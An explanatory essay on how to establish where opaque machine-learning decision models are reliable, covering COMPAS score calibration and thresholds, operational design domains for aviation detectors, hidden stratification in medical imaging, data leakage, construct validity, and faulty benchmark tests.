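# Opaque machine-learning decision systems with unknown reliability: valid domains, error rates and validation before use

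## What it means to know where a decision model works

Hospitals, benefit offices, police forces and courts use machine-learning models to help decide individual cases. A developer uses a learning program to fit a mathematical function to past cases with known outcomes. That function then turns the details of a new case into a score or a label. A decision model is a trained model whose output makes or informs a decision about a case. The term covers both an equation with six inputs and a large language model that drafts the ruling on a benefit claim.

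Critics of these models tend to run together two complaints, that the models are opaque and that their reliability is unknown. A model is opaque when the person affected, and sometimes even its maker, cannot find out how it reached an output. Its reliability is unknown when nobody has established for which cases its outputs are valid, or how often they are wrong. The second complaint gets less attention. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and argue that most debate about AI ethics assumes the product works and so skips the prior question of whether it does. Their cases come from a repository that journalists and others compile, so they show how systems fail but not how often.

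### A score of 8

COMPAS is a risk assessment that the company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to American courts, prisons and probation departments. It scores people from 1 to 10 on several measures, including their risk of committing new crimes. A score of 8 on that measure does not mean the person has an 80% chance of committing a new crime.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains the score as a rank. The vendor orders the raw scores of a comparison population, the norm group, from lowest to highest and cuts them into ten roughly equal parts. An 8 means that the person's raw score is above about 70% of that group and below the top 20%. The agency that uses the tool chooses among eight norm groups, split by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a mixture), so the same questionnaire answers can produce a different score if the agency chooses a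 different group. The guide labels scores of 8 to 10 "high", which means high relative to the norm group. It cautions that if the norm group consists of very violent offenders, a low score need not mean a low risk of violence.

Estimating the probability of rearrest for a score of 8 requires following people who received that score and counting how many are rearrested. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) did this for the state's customised version of the tool, using 16,303 probation cases from 2009 in counties outside New York City. Of the 1,694 people who scored 8, the lowest score in the "high" band, police rearrested fewer than half (42.6%) within two years.

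The 42.6% figure is itself an average across groups with different rates. At a score of 8, the rate was 45.8% for people on probation for offences under the state's penal law and 26.3% for those convicted under the vehicle and traffic law, who were mostly drink-drivers. An officer who applies the overall figure to a drink-driver overstates the risk by more than half.

Statisticians distinguish calibration from discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the people to whom a model assigns a 40% risk, about 40% should turn out positive. Discrimination is the ability to rank people by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive person scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A model with a respectable AUC can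 still give badly wrong probabilities. Lansing reports an AUC of 0.71 overall and 0.68 within each of the two legal groups, so the scale ranks drink-drivers about as well as it ranks everyone else. Yet the same score corresponds to risks nearly 20 percentage points apart in the two groups.

Lansing also found that actual and expected rearrest rates were close across the ten scores, and counts this as evidence of calibration. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the expected rates came from a curve that Lansing fitted to the outcomes of the same cases. The agreement shows that the curve fits those outcomes, but it doesn't test probabilities stated in advance.

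### Thresholds and errors

A score turns into a decision at a threshold, the value at which somebody starts to act. Suppose an agency treats everyone with an 8 or more as a future rearrest. A false positive is then a person at or above 8 whom police do not rearrest, and a false negative is a person below 8 whom they do. Sensitivity is the share of the truly positive cases that the threshold catches. Specificity is the share of the truly negative cases that it leaves alone. The study does not itself treat "high" as a yes-or-no forecast, but its counts are detailed enough to work out what would follow if an agency did, at two different thresholds:

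| Threshold | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5,522 | about 2,550 | about 2,570 | 54% | 76% |
| 5 or more | 10,243 | about 5,730 | about 1,020 | 82% | 47% |

Both rows describe the same model. Lowering the threshold flags about 1,550 more of the people whom police went on to rearrest, but it also produces about 3,180 more false alarms. Which row is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who suffers it, and that can't be determined from the data.

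A model's error rate therefore applies only at the threshold where it was measured, and vendors and users sometimes assume different thresholds. Raji and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching product, Rekognition, at its default setting and found that it falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress to a database of police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%. Yet its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it had not known it should change the default.

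### Why an error rate needs a population

Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 10,000 cases, half of them positive. It correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 positives and wrongly flags 500 of the 5,000 negatives, so nine in ten of its flags are correct.

If an office screens every claim for fraud instead of just the suspicious ones, only 1% of cases might be positive. Out of 10,000 claims, the same model would catch 90 of the 100 positives and raise false alarms on 10% of the 9,900 negatives, or 990 claims. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, would be right. In general, if p is the share of positive cases (the base rate), the share of alarms that are right is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). At a base rate of 10%, only half the alarms are right.

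Overall accuracy hides this difference, because the model is right in 90% of cases in both populations. In the 1% population, a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of cases. The claim "This system is 90% accurate" is therefore incomplete without the population, which anyone acting on an alarm needs to know. The New York figures show the same effect in a milder form. Police rearrested 40.9% of the penal-law group and 15.9% of the traffic-law group, and a score of 8 carried a different risk in each group.

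The worked example is also optimistic because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the population changes, and in practice they can change too. Developers usually estimate them with a held-out test, in which they keep some cases out of training, run the finished model on those cases and count the errors. The held-out cases come from the same source as the training data, so the test measures performance on cases of that kind. It does not measure the effect of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and those it is used on. Lansing's results hint at what can happen with cases that are rare in the training data. The data behind the New York equation included few very young or older people, and the scale later underestimated rearrest by 6 to 10 percentage points at ages 16 to 18 and overestimated it by up to 12 points from age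 44 upwards.

### What a reliability statement has to contain

Before acting on the score of 8, the officer needs a statement with four parts. Lansing's study contains most of the information needed to write it for the New York scale.

1. What the output claims. Here it is a new arrest for any felony or misdemeanour within two years of starting probation. That is narrower than "will reoffend", because police do not detect every offence and an arrest does not prove one. The two years also include time that some people spent in jail, with less opportunity for a new arrest.
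2. The cases it covers. The evidence concerns people on probation in New York State, outside the city, in 2009. A different population needs its own evidence. *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), which dealt with defendants in New York City's mental health courts, noted that earlier research had found fair to good accuracy in general, but that nobody yet knew whether the tool was valid for people with serious and persistent mental illness.
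3. The error rate, with its uncertainty. At a score of 8 the rearrest rate is 42.6%, and with 1,694 people the usual 95% interval runs from about 40% to 45%. That interval reflects chance in the sample and nothing else. It does not allow for a change in policing since 2009, or for the gap between drink-drivers and everyone else.
4. What happens outside those cases. A model might decline to give an output, or its instructions might send the case to a person or to another tool. New York recommends against using COMPAS on anyone under 17 and prefers a separate youth assessment. Lansing's data contain 16-year-olds all the same, so the recommendation alone did not keep such cases out.

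A model's valid domain is the set of cases and conditions for which there is evidence that its outputs meet a stated error rate. Engineers and chemists have formal ways of describing this domain. The model may still give a correct output for a case outside it, but nobody has grounds to assume it will.

### Opacity

None of the four parts covers how the model works inside. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced an output. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical analysis of computer methods, likewise defines the steps that justify a result as relative to an agent, so the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another.

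*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) sorts opacity by its cause, much as Jenna Burrell did in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). One cause is secrecy. When a Wisconsin judge cited a COMPAS assessment in sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the tool produced its scores, because the company treats the algorithm as a trade secret. The mathematics behind such scores can be simple. New York's recidivism scale is a single regression equation with six inputs, including age at first arrest and the number of arrests per year since, and any statistician with the coefficients could recompute a score. A court can remove opacity caused by secrecy by ordering disclosure.

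Lack of expertise is another cause of opacity. Only a specialist may understand software that several teams have patched over many years, and the remedy is to hire one. Neither this remedy nor the previous one works when the cause is the model's inherent complexity. A deep-learning system computes its output from a very large number of fitted values, and no one, including its programmers, can restate the computation as reasons a person could follow. For such systems, Chesterman sees a choice between finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation, and keeping some decisions away from machines.

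### Readable rules and tested models

Since opacity concerns access to the workings and reliability concerns evidence about the results, either problem can occur without the other.

Idaho's formula for Medicaid assistance was readable, but nobody had properly validated it. The state set out in 2011 to build a formula that would determine the assistance given to people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When recipients saw their allowances drop sharply and asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret, until a court ordered its disclosure. According to the ACLU lawyer in the case, quoted by Raji and colleagues, the state had thrown out two-thirds of its historical records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and had then built the formula on the rest. Disclosure exposed the bad data, but someone could read every term of the formula and still not know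 how many recipients had been given too little. Finding that out requires comparing the formula's amounts with what people actually needed.

Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that its own programmers could not explain, but anyone could tell how well it played by counting its wins. Reliability is easy to establish in Go because the rules fix every legal position and every game ends in a clear result. Medicine is closer to the decisions at issue here. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism remains unclear if clinical trials show a net benefit, and doctors can use those trials to tell patients the risks.

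Some philosophers hold that a person may justifiably believe the outputs of a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view called computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) concludes from this view that establishing reliability does not require understanding the process's inner workings. *Beyond transparency* (2025) lists the grounds for such a belief, all of them external to the algorithm: formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of experts, and the research culture around the system. These grounds differ a good deal in strength. A capable team is a reason for some confidence, but a doctor cannot infer from it how often the alarm is false.

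Reliabilism also faces the population problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a clinician and a model that disagree about a patient. Deferring to whichever is more reliable requires choosing a population in which to compare them. This could be the whole population, the local community, a protected group or everyone with the same disease, and which of the two is more reliable may depend on the choice. The paper concludes that reliabilism, as it stands, does not resolve such disagreements.

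Even a perfectly measured error rate would not answer every objection to opacity. Chesterman points out that a judge owes the defendant reasons, and that a sentence that varied with the defendant's race would be unacceptable even if the statistics supported it.

But the two problems often occur together. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for visa applicants in Britain who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Raji and colleagues report that experts for the students' union and for the government later disputed the method's accuracy, estimating error rates from 1% to 30%. If the error rate means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 tests were wrongly classified as invalid.

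## How a valid domain is written down

A probation officer with a COMPAS score needs to know whether the person being assessed is among the cases the evidence covers, so someone must have described those cases beforehand. Vehicle and aircraft engineers, chemical regulators and medical regulators have each developed a way to do this. Engineers mainly describe the surroundings in which a system works, chemical regulators the input it receives, and medical regulators the patient.

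### Conditions, molecules and patients

Engineers call their version of a valid domain the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. There it means the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day. A newer standard, ISO 34503, separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle may actually meet. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can specify these real conditions completely. Designers therefore write an ODD as close to them as they can, and must make sure that the system switches off outside it.

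In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for one list of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that contains the trained model. For a camera system, the first list might give weather and altitude, and the second might add brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. The model's range may also be narrower than the system's, for instance if the model performs well enough only in better weather.

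The guidance was written ahead of future rules and is not yet binding. EASA proposed formal specifications in 2025, and in a paper for a September 2026 conference it asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". Developers have to work out much of the method themselves. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the model.

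An ODD on its own states only where engineers intend the system to work. If they list "daylight", it becomes part of the valid domain once tests in daylight show an acceptable error rate.

Chemical regulators use models that predict a substance's toxicity or other properties from its molecular structure. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed on five principles for validating such models. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. The applicability domain is the region of inputs in which the modeller expects reliable predictions. A modeller might describe it by the range of molecular weights in the training data and the chemical groups that occur there. A pesticide that contains phosphorus would then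 fall outside the domain of a toxicity model fitted to simple alcohols. Under the OECD's 2023 assessment framework, an assessor also checks, for each prediction, whether the substance falls inside the domain and whether the prediction is reliable enough for the decision.

In medicine, the manufacturer states an intended use and the regulator reviews the evidence for it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The intended use statement covers adults with diabetes not yet diagnosed with the eye disease and specifies the camera. It excludes pregnant patients and people who have had laser treatment in the eye, among others. The main trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and found sensitivity and specificity both close to 90%. Together, the intended use and trial results are nearly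 a full reliability statement, but they define the domain by patients and equipment, while the model receives only an image.

### A specification for a runway camera

Cappi and colleagues, from Airbus, the French railway company SNCF and French research bodies, use the example of a system that estimates an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a nose camera's picture. A trained detector first draws a box around the runway, then a further stage finds the runway's four corners, and the system calculates the position from these corners using conventional geometry. The specification below is for the detector.

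The designers must first define a correct output. Cappi and colleagues ask for a box that contains the whole runway with a margin of x pixels on each side, but they don't specify x. The detector's error rate can't be calculated until someone does. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) later tested a detector on the same task. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together.

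Six parameters then describe where the aircraft is and how it is tilted:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 2.2° to 3.8° downwards |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | up to 4° either side |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° either side |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | level to 8° down |
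| Roll | up to 10° either side |

The sideways limit is an angle, so the distance the aircraft may be off the centreline grows from about 10 m at the near end of the distance range to about 390 m at the far end.

The domain definition then excludes some conditions. The runway must be fully visible and have the standard painted stripes at its start. The aircraft must be approaching only one runway, because an object detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot means to use. The approach must take place in clear daylight, without cloud, rain or other bad weather.

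The daylight condition had more to do with the designers' tools than with the detector. The team made their training images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they excluded both from the domain. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and lighting, and declared the restriction obsolete. The new images allow testing in those conditions, but only good results there would justify extending the valid domain.

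Conditions can also rule out combinations that the ranges allow. The aiming point lies 300 m beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 150 m from the aiming point has already crossed the start, and a forward-facing camera cannot capture the whole runway. The visibility condition therefore excludes the last part of the distance range, although the table alone does not show this.

The designers then translate the list into properties of the image. Given the camera's focal length and the aircraft's position and tilt, two standard matrices convert the runway's corners into pixel positions, so the designers can calculate from the permitted ranges where the runway can appear and how large it can be. They express weather as a range of brightness and contrast. They also sort the features people use to recognise a runway by importance. The four-sided outline and the main markings are essential,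 a control tower or tyre marks may help, and the colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. Even this sorting depends on distance, because from far enough away the markings disappear and a runway looks much like a stretch of motorway.

Finally, each region needs evidence. Cappi and colleagues require images from a suitable source that cover the whole domain, follow the specified distribution and carry accurate labels. Their training positions span the landing ranges, and their airports are spread around the world. But they found few images in which the runway looks large, so they have little data from close to the ground. They deferred the question of whether synthetic images can substitute for real ones. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images fell inside the six ranges, and they discarded the rest before training.

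All of that evidence concerns the data, but a valid domain also needs results. A finished entry for one region might cover approaches from one to two nautical miles out, in clear daylight, with one marked runway in full view and brightness within stated limits. It would give the share of wrong boxes in that region, the number of images and airports used to calculate it, and an instruction to hand control back to the pilot when conditions fall outside the region.

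### How the combinations multiply

As one way to check that data cover a domain, EASA suggests dividing every parameter into bands and counting the data points in each combination of bands, or cell. With five bands for each of the six landing parameters, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Dario and colleagues used 2,212 synthetic test images, which could cover at most 14% of them. Adding cloud, the height of the sun, the runway surface and image brightness, also with five bands each, brings the total to ten parameters and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Testing one image from each cell, at one image per second, would take 113 days. This would still give almost no information about the error rate in each cell, because the precision of the estimate depends on sample size.

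In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for reducing the number of cells before testing. Their test case is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. Combined with nine possible values for the previous advice, these bands produce 55,296,000 cells.

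They reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and holding the other aircraft in level flight. Then they removed encounters that cannot end in a near-collision, which they define as a gap of 100 feet or less. An aircraft that changes height by at most 3,200 feet a minute can close the gap by about 53 feet each second, so with ten seconds left, only gaps of up to about 630 feet can shrink to 100 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

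A cell counts as covered once a single test case falls in it. The 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations covered 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Low coverage is unsurprising because those simulations were run for other purposes, but it shows that a very large test set can miss almost all of a domain. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

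Stefani and colleagues say that the last reduction, of about 60%, keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on their assumptions. The much larger reduction before it removed every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder, although the written domain includes them. Tests confined to converging or level aircraft would not reveal a system that wrongly tells a descending pilot to climb, which could turn a harmless encounter into a conflict. They do stress that coverage shows only that someone tested a region, and that the model may still behave wrongly there.

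### Drawing the boundary from data

Several of the same researchers at the German Aerospace Center have also tried the reverse, deriving the operating conditions from recordings (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). This is meant to help where experts cannot say beforehand how the parameters depend on one another.

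Their program places a bell-shaped hill over every recorded state, wide where records lie close together and narrow where they are sparse. For any new point x it combines the heights of the hills, αᵢ(x), into one score between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

A point scores high if it is very close to even one record, and near 0 if it is far from every record. Points that score above a threshold belong to the domain. The team set the threshold so that about 10% of further records of the same kind should fall outside. If engineers know of states that the domain must exclude, the program shrinks the high-scoring regions around nearby records until those states fall below the threshold.

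The researchers tested this method on vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. They already had a list of permitted ranges for both to check the results against. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59% of the points inside the known vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

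The method did much better than the simplest alternative, which is to draw the tightest convex shape around all the records. In a region the team had cut out of the vertical data, the convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points, while the method wrongly accepted 4.2%.

These figures measure agreement with a list of ranges, not whether the collision-avoidance advice was right. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary follows where data are dense, so a dangerous state that occurs often in the recordings stays inside it. A domain drawn around a set of recordings will also look well covered by those same recordings, so a coverage check needs test cases that weren't used to draw the boundary.

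### Can anyone list the conditions that matter?

Every method so far needs someone to choose the parameters. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain a system has to work in. A model learns to find runways from examples because nobody can write down in pixels what every runway looks like. If they are right, it may be unreasonable to expect a precise list of the conditions under which such a model works.

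The objection is too strong, because one can specify the conditions for a task without specifying the task itself. A driving licence can restrict someone to driving in daylight without describing how that person sees. But this works because long experience shows that darkness affects most people's sight in similar ways. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained model, and the conditions people think to name may not be the ones that change its output.

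Dario and colleagues' detector made a mistake in 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. They then added random speckle to the same images, leaving the aircraft's recorded position and tilt unchanged. The detector made mistakes in 31.9% of images at the mildest of three speckle levels and 81.6% at the strongest. A list such as "daylight, no fog" describes the clean and speckled images equally well, despite this large difference in error rates. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify all possible backgrounds in images.

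The engineers respond by pairing the system-level list with limits on the input itself. Dario and colleagues built a check for each. The system-level check compares the aircraft's position and tilt with the six landing ranges. The image-level check measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejects images with values more extreme than almost any in the training data. They also added a check on the detector's internal values, which is a method for judging single outputs.

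With all three in place, images that the system accepted and got wrong fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of the test set. The price was that the checks also rejected 31.1% of the test set for no good reason, since the detector had handled those images correctly. Halving the errors sounds like a fair return, but a program that rejected images at random would remove errors too. A pilot needs to know how often the system is wrong on the images it accepts, and that follows from the published figures:

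| Checks in use | Images accepted | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% |
| Landing ranges | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Landing ranges and image limits | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Both, plus internal values | 59.2% | 17.7% |

On this evidence, the written domain barely separates images the detector gets right from those it gets wrong. The detector was wrong on 19.6% of images inside the landing ranges and 22.4% of those outside, although it was trained only on images from inside. Adding the image limits hardly changed the error rate.

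The image limits rejected nearly all the speckled pictures, including those the detector had handled correctly. With one type of blur, at medium strength, they let through about 85% of the images the detector got wrong.

This demonstration used a small detector, a strict definition of error and four crude measurements, so better-chosen limits may well do better. Dario and colleagues judge that the checks turn away too many good images for safety-critical use. Pairing the two kinds of limit is still sensible, because each can catch problems that the other cannot. But a limit marks the edge of a valid domain only if the error rate is acceptable on one side and worse on the other, and engineers can find that out only by testing on both sides. They have to use sampling to cover features that nobody can list, such as backgrounds. For example, a team can test at many airports and report the average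 error rate, which then applies to similar airports.

### A model that accepts any text

A valid domain is harder to write down for language models. The runway detector receives pictures from one camera position during one manoeuvre, while a general-purpose chatbot accepts anything a person can type. Text has no equivalent of distance or approach angle, and inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer while barely changing the length, vocabulary or topic.

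Writing a domain becomes feasible once somebody fixes the job. Suppose a benefits office wants a model to flag letters that contain new medical evidence. Its specification might read:

- Output: whether the letter contains medical evidence that is not already on file. Missing such evidence is the serious error.
- Set-up: one named version of the model, with fixed instructions and no access to the web.
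- Inputs: typed letters from claimants, in English or Spanish, up to four pages long.
- Exclusions: appeals, handwritten letters and machine translations.
- Evidence: the share of relevant letters missed, for each language and length, measured on this office's own post.
- Outside the domain: a caseworker reads the letter.

Software can enforce the limits on language and length, but it would have difficulty detecting that a claimant has described a rare illness in an unusual way, which could matter more. The specification also covers the whole application, not just the model, so the office would have to collect its evidence again if it changed the instructions or the supplier replaced the model.

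No developer of a general-purpose language model appears to publish a domain of this kind, with error rates for each region. Developers publish benchmark scores, usage policies and model cards, which are short documents on a model's training, intended uses and test results. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 sets one operating condition by listing eight supported languages and putting all others out of scope. Usage policies prohibit some applications, mostly because they are harmful or illegal, but a model can often be wrong in a legal application too. The benefits office would have to write its own specification and gather the evidence for it.

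## Why a good test score does not show where a model works

A benefits office would normally start evaluating its letter-reading model with a held-out test, which uses letters the developer set aside at random. If the model gets 50 out of 1,000 of these letters wrong, the office can expect it to get about 5% of future letters wrong, provided they come from the same source.

This reasoning is sound because random selection makes the 1,000 letters a fair sample of the pile, and a model can't have memorised letters that played no part in its training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

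But the office also needs to know how the error rate varies between kinds of letters. If one letter in ten is in Spanish, a 5% error rate could mean 1% on the English letters and about 40% on the Spanish ones. The contract also depends on the test letters having stayed out of training, the answers used for marking capturing what the office cares about, and the scoring being right. Even when all of this holds, two models with the same score can behave very differently on letters from elsewhere.

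### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model designed to detect pneumothorax and 13 other conditions in chest X-rays. Its data came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, about the same as in the published work it reproduced.

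A radiologist on the team looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set by whether they showed a drain and measured the model's performance on each group. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. A positive result was right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% of the time in the group without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, the average mostly reflected performance on the easier group.

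A hospital that bought this model to catch collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) would mostly care about untreated patients, because the condition can kill them. The model does worst on these patients and better on those with a drain, who are already receiving treatment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for this difference in performance between subgroups that nobody has labelled in the data. They also found it in a hip-fracture model that had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. The model detected 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones. These groups were small (81 and 38 cases), so the figures are rough. Still, cervical fractures were only 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 misses.

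Poor performance matters less for some groups of cases than for others. In a collection of limb X-rays, a model's AUC was 0.98 on films that showed metal hardware but 0.76 on those that showed degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the degenerative cases carried an abnormal label in the collection, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that missing them would do much harm.

Developers can look for hidden groups by listing subgroups in advance and labelling the test data, but this finds only the groups that somebody thought of. Reading the errors, as the radiologist did, can reveal groups that nobody listed, although a reader may overlook a rare one. A program can also sort the test cases into clusters by the model's internal values and compare error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error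 cluster. But on the limb X-rays, the clusters barely differed in how often the films showed hardware or joint disease.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical-imaging models perform poorly do not always match the patient and scan details that developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a further difficulty for clustering. Training pushes a network to ignore nuisance features, such as small differences in how a machine took the image, so the network's internal values may not separate the films on which those differences cause errors. A table of error rates by age, sex and hospital is useful evidence about those groups, but a serious weakness may not follow any of those divisions.

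### When the answers leak into training

A held-out score is also unreliable if information about the test cases has reached the model, a problem known as leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sort leakage into eight types in three groups.

In the simplest group, developers fail to keep training and test data apart at some step. They might fill in missing values using averages from the whole dataset, which carries information from the test cases into the training cases. In another group, the model uses an input that it should not have. For example, a model that predicts whether an office will refuse a claim might use the number of appeal forms the office sent out. It will score very well on the test but be useless on a new claim, because the office has not yet sent any forms for it.

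The remaining group covers test cases that do not represent the cases people want to know about. The chest X-ray collection has an average of 3.6 films per patient. Splitting it at random by film would put many patients in both the training and test sets, so the score would partly reflect how well the model handles patients whose films it was trained on.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. In law, one review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. The list shows that the mistake is common among trained researchers, but it can't show what share of all research is affected, because it collects reviews that found errors.

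Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined several prominent papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Another had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression. They found the errors by going through the code and data, and report that nobody could have caught any of them by reading the papers. A hospital or court that receives only a vendor's summary of test results has even less information to check than readers of those papers had.

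### Predicting one thing and claiming another

Even a clean test measures only how well a system's outputs agree with the recorded outcomes. It does not establish construct validity, which is the degree to which an output measures the property people take it to measure. New York's COMPAS scale, for example, predicts arrests, and even perfect predictions of arrest would not show how dangerous someone is.

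*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in the job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. People also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so an accurate forecast does not measure diligence or show that rejecting the applicant is justified.

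Their example of university admissions shows how the gap can arise in a model that predicts well. Suppose university marks depend on a student's test score X₁ and on the quality of their school X₂, with weights β₁ and β₂. If a developer leaves out school quality, the weight on the test score becomes

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

In an invented example, one extra test point is worth 1 mark among students from equally good schools, and each step up in school quality is worth 2 marks. Students with one extra test point come, on average, from schools half a step better. The formula then gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 marks per test point. The forecasts are right on average, but half of the predicted difference between two students reflects their schools. If the university takes a low forecast to mean a low capacity to learn, it penalises students for having gone to poor schools.

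If two interpretations of a model's score both fit all the recorded outcomes, an accuracy figure based on those outcomes can't show which is right, and neither can more data of the same kind. Health officials who record 1,000 cases of a disease have the same problem. They can't tell from the count whether 10,000 people caught it and testing found a tenth of them, or 2,000 caught it and testing found half. Both problems require a different kind of evidence, which the officials could get from a survey that tests people at random.

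This limits what institutions can claim about models of human behaviour without ruling out their use. An employer can use a retention forecast to plan recruitment without any theory of diligence. Some constructs are also well defined and measurable. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic eye disease, which has a clinical definition and produces visible changes in the retina, so it makes sense to detect it from photographs and to use specialists' gradings as the standard. Using the model to guide referrals at a particular clinic would still require separate evidence.

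Test data may also lack outcomes for some of the people the model will judge. An employer mostly sees the job performance of people it hired, so a test on past employees doesn't show how well the model judges the kind of applicant the employer used to reject.

### Faulty tests and undefined failures

Test scores for language models can also be wrong because a program or another model often has to grade long, open-ended answers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. It grades each solution by running automatic tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

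That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the rest. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and training on the problems raises it, so a score of 80% on this benchmark could be too low or too high.

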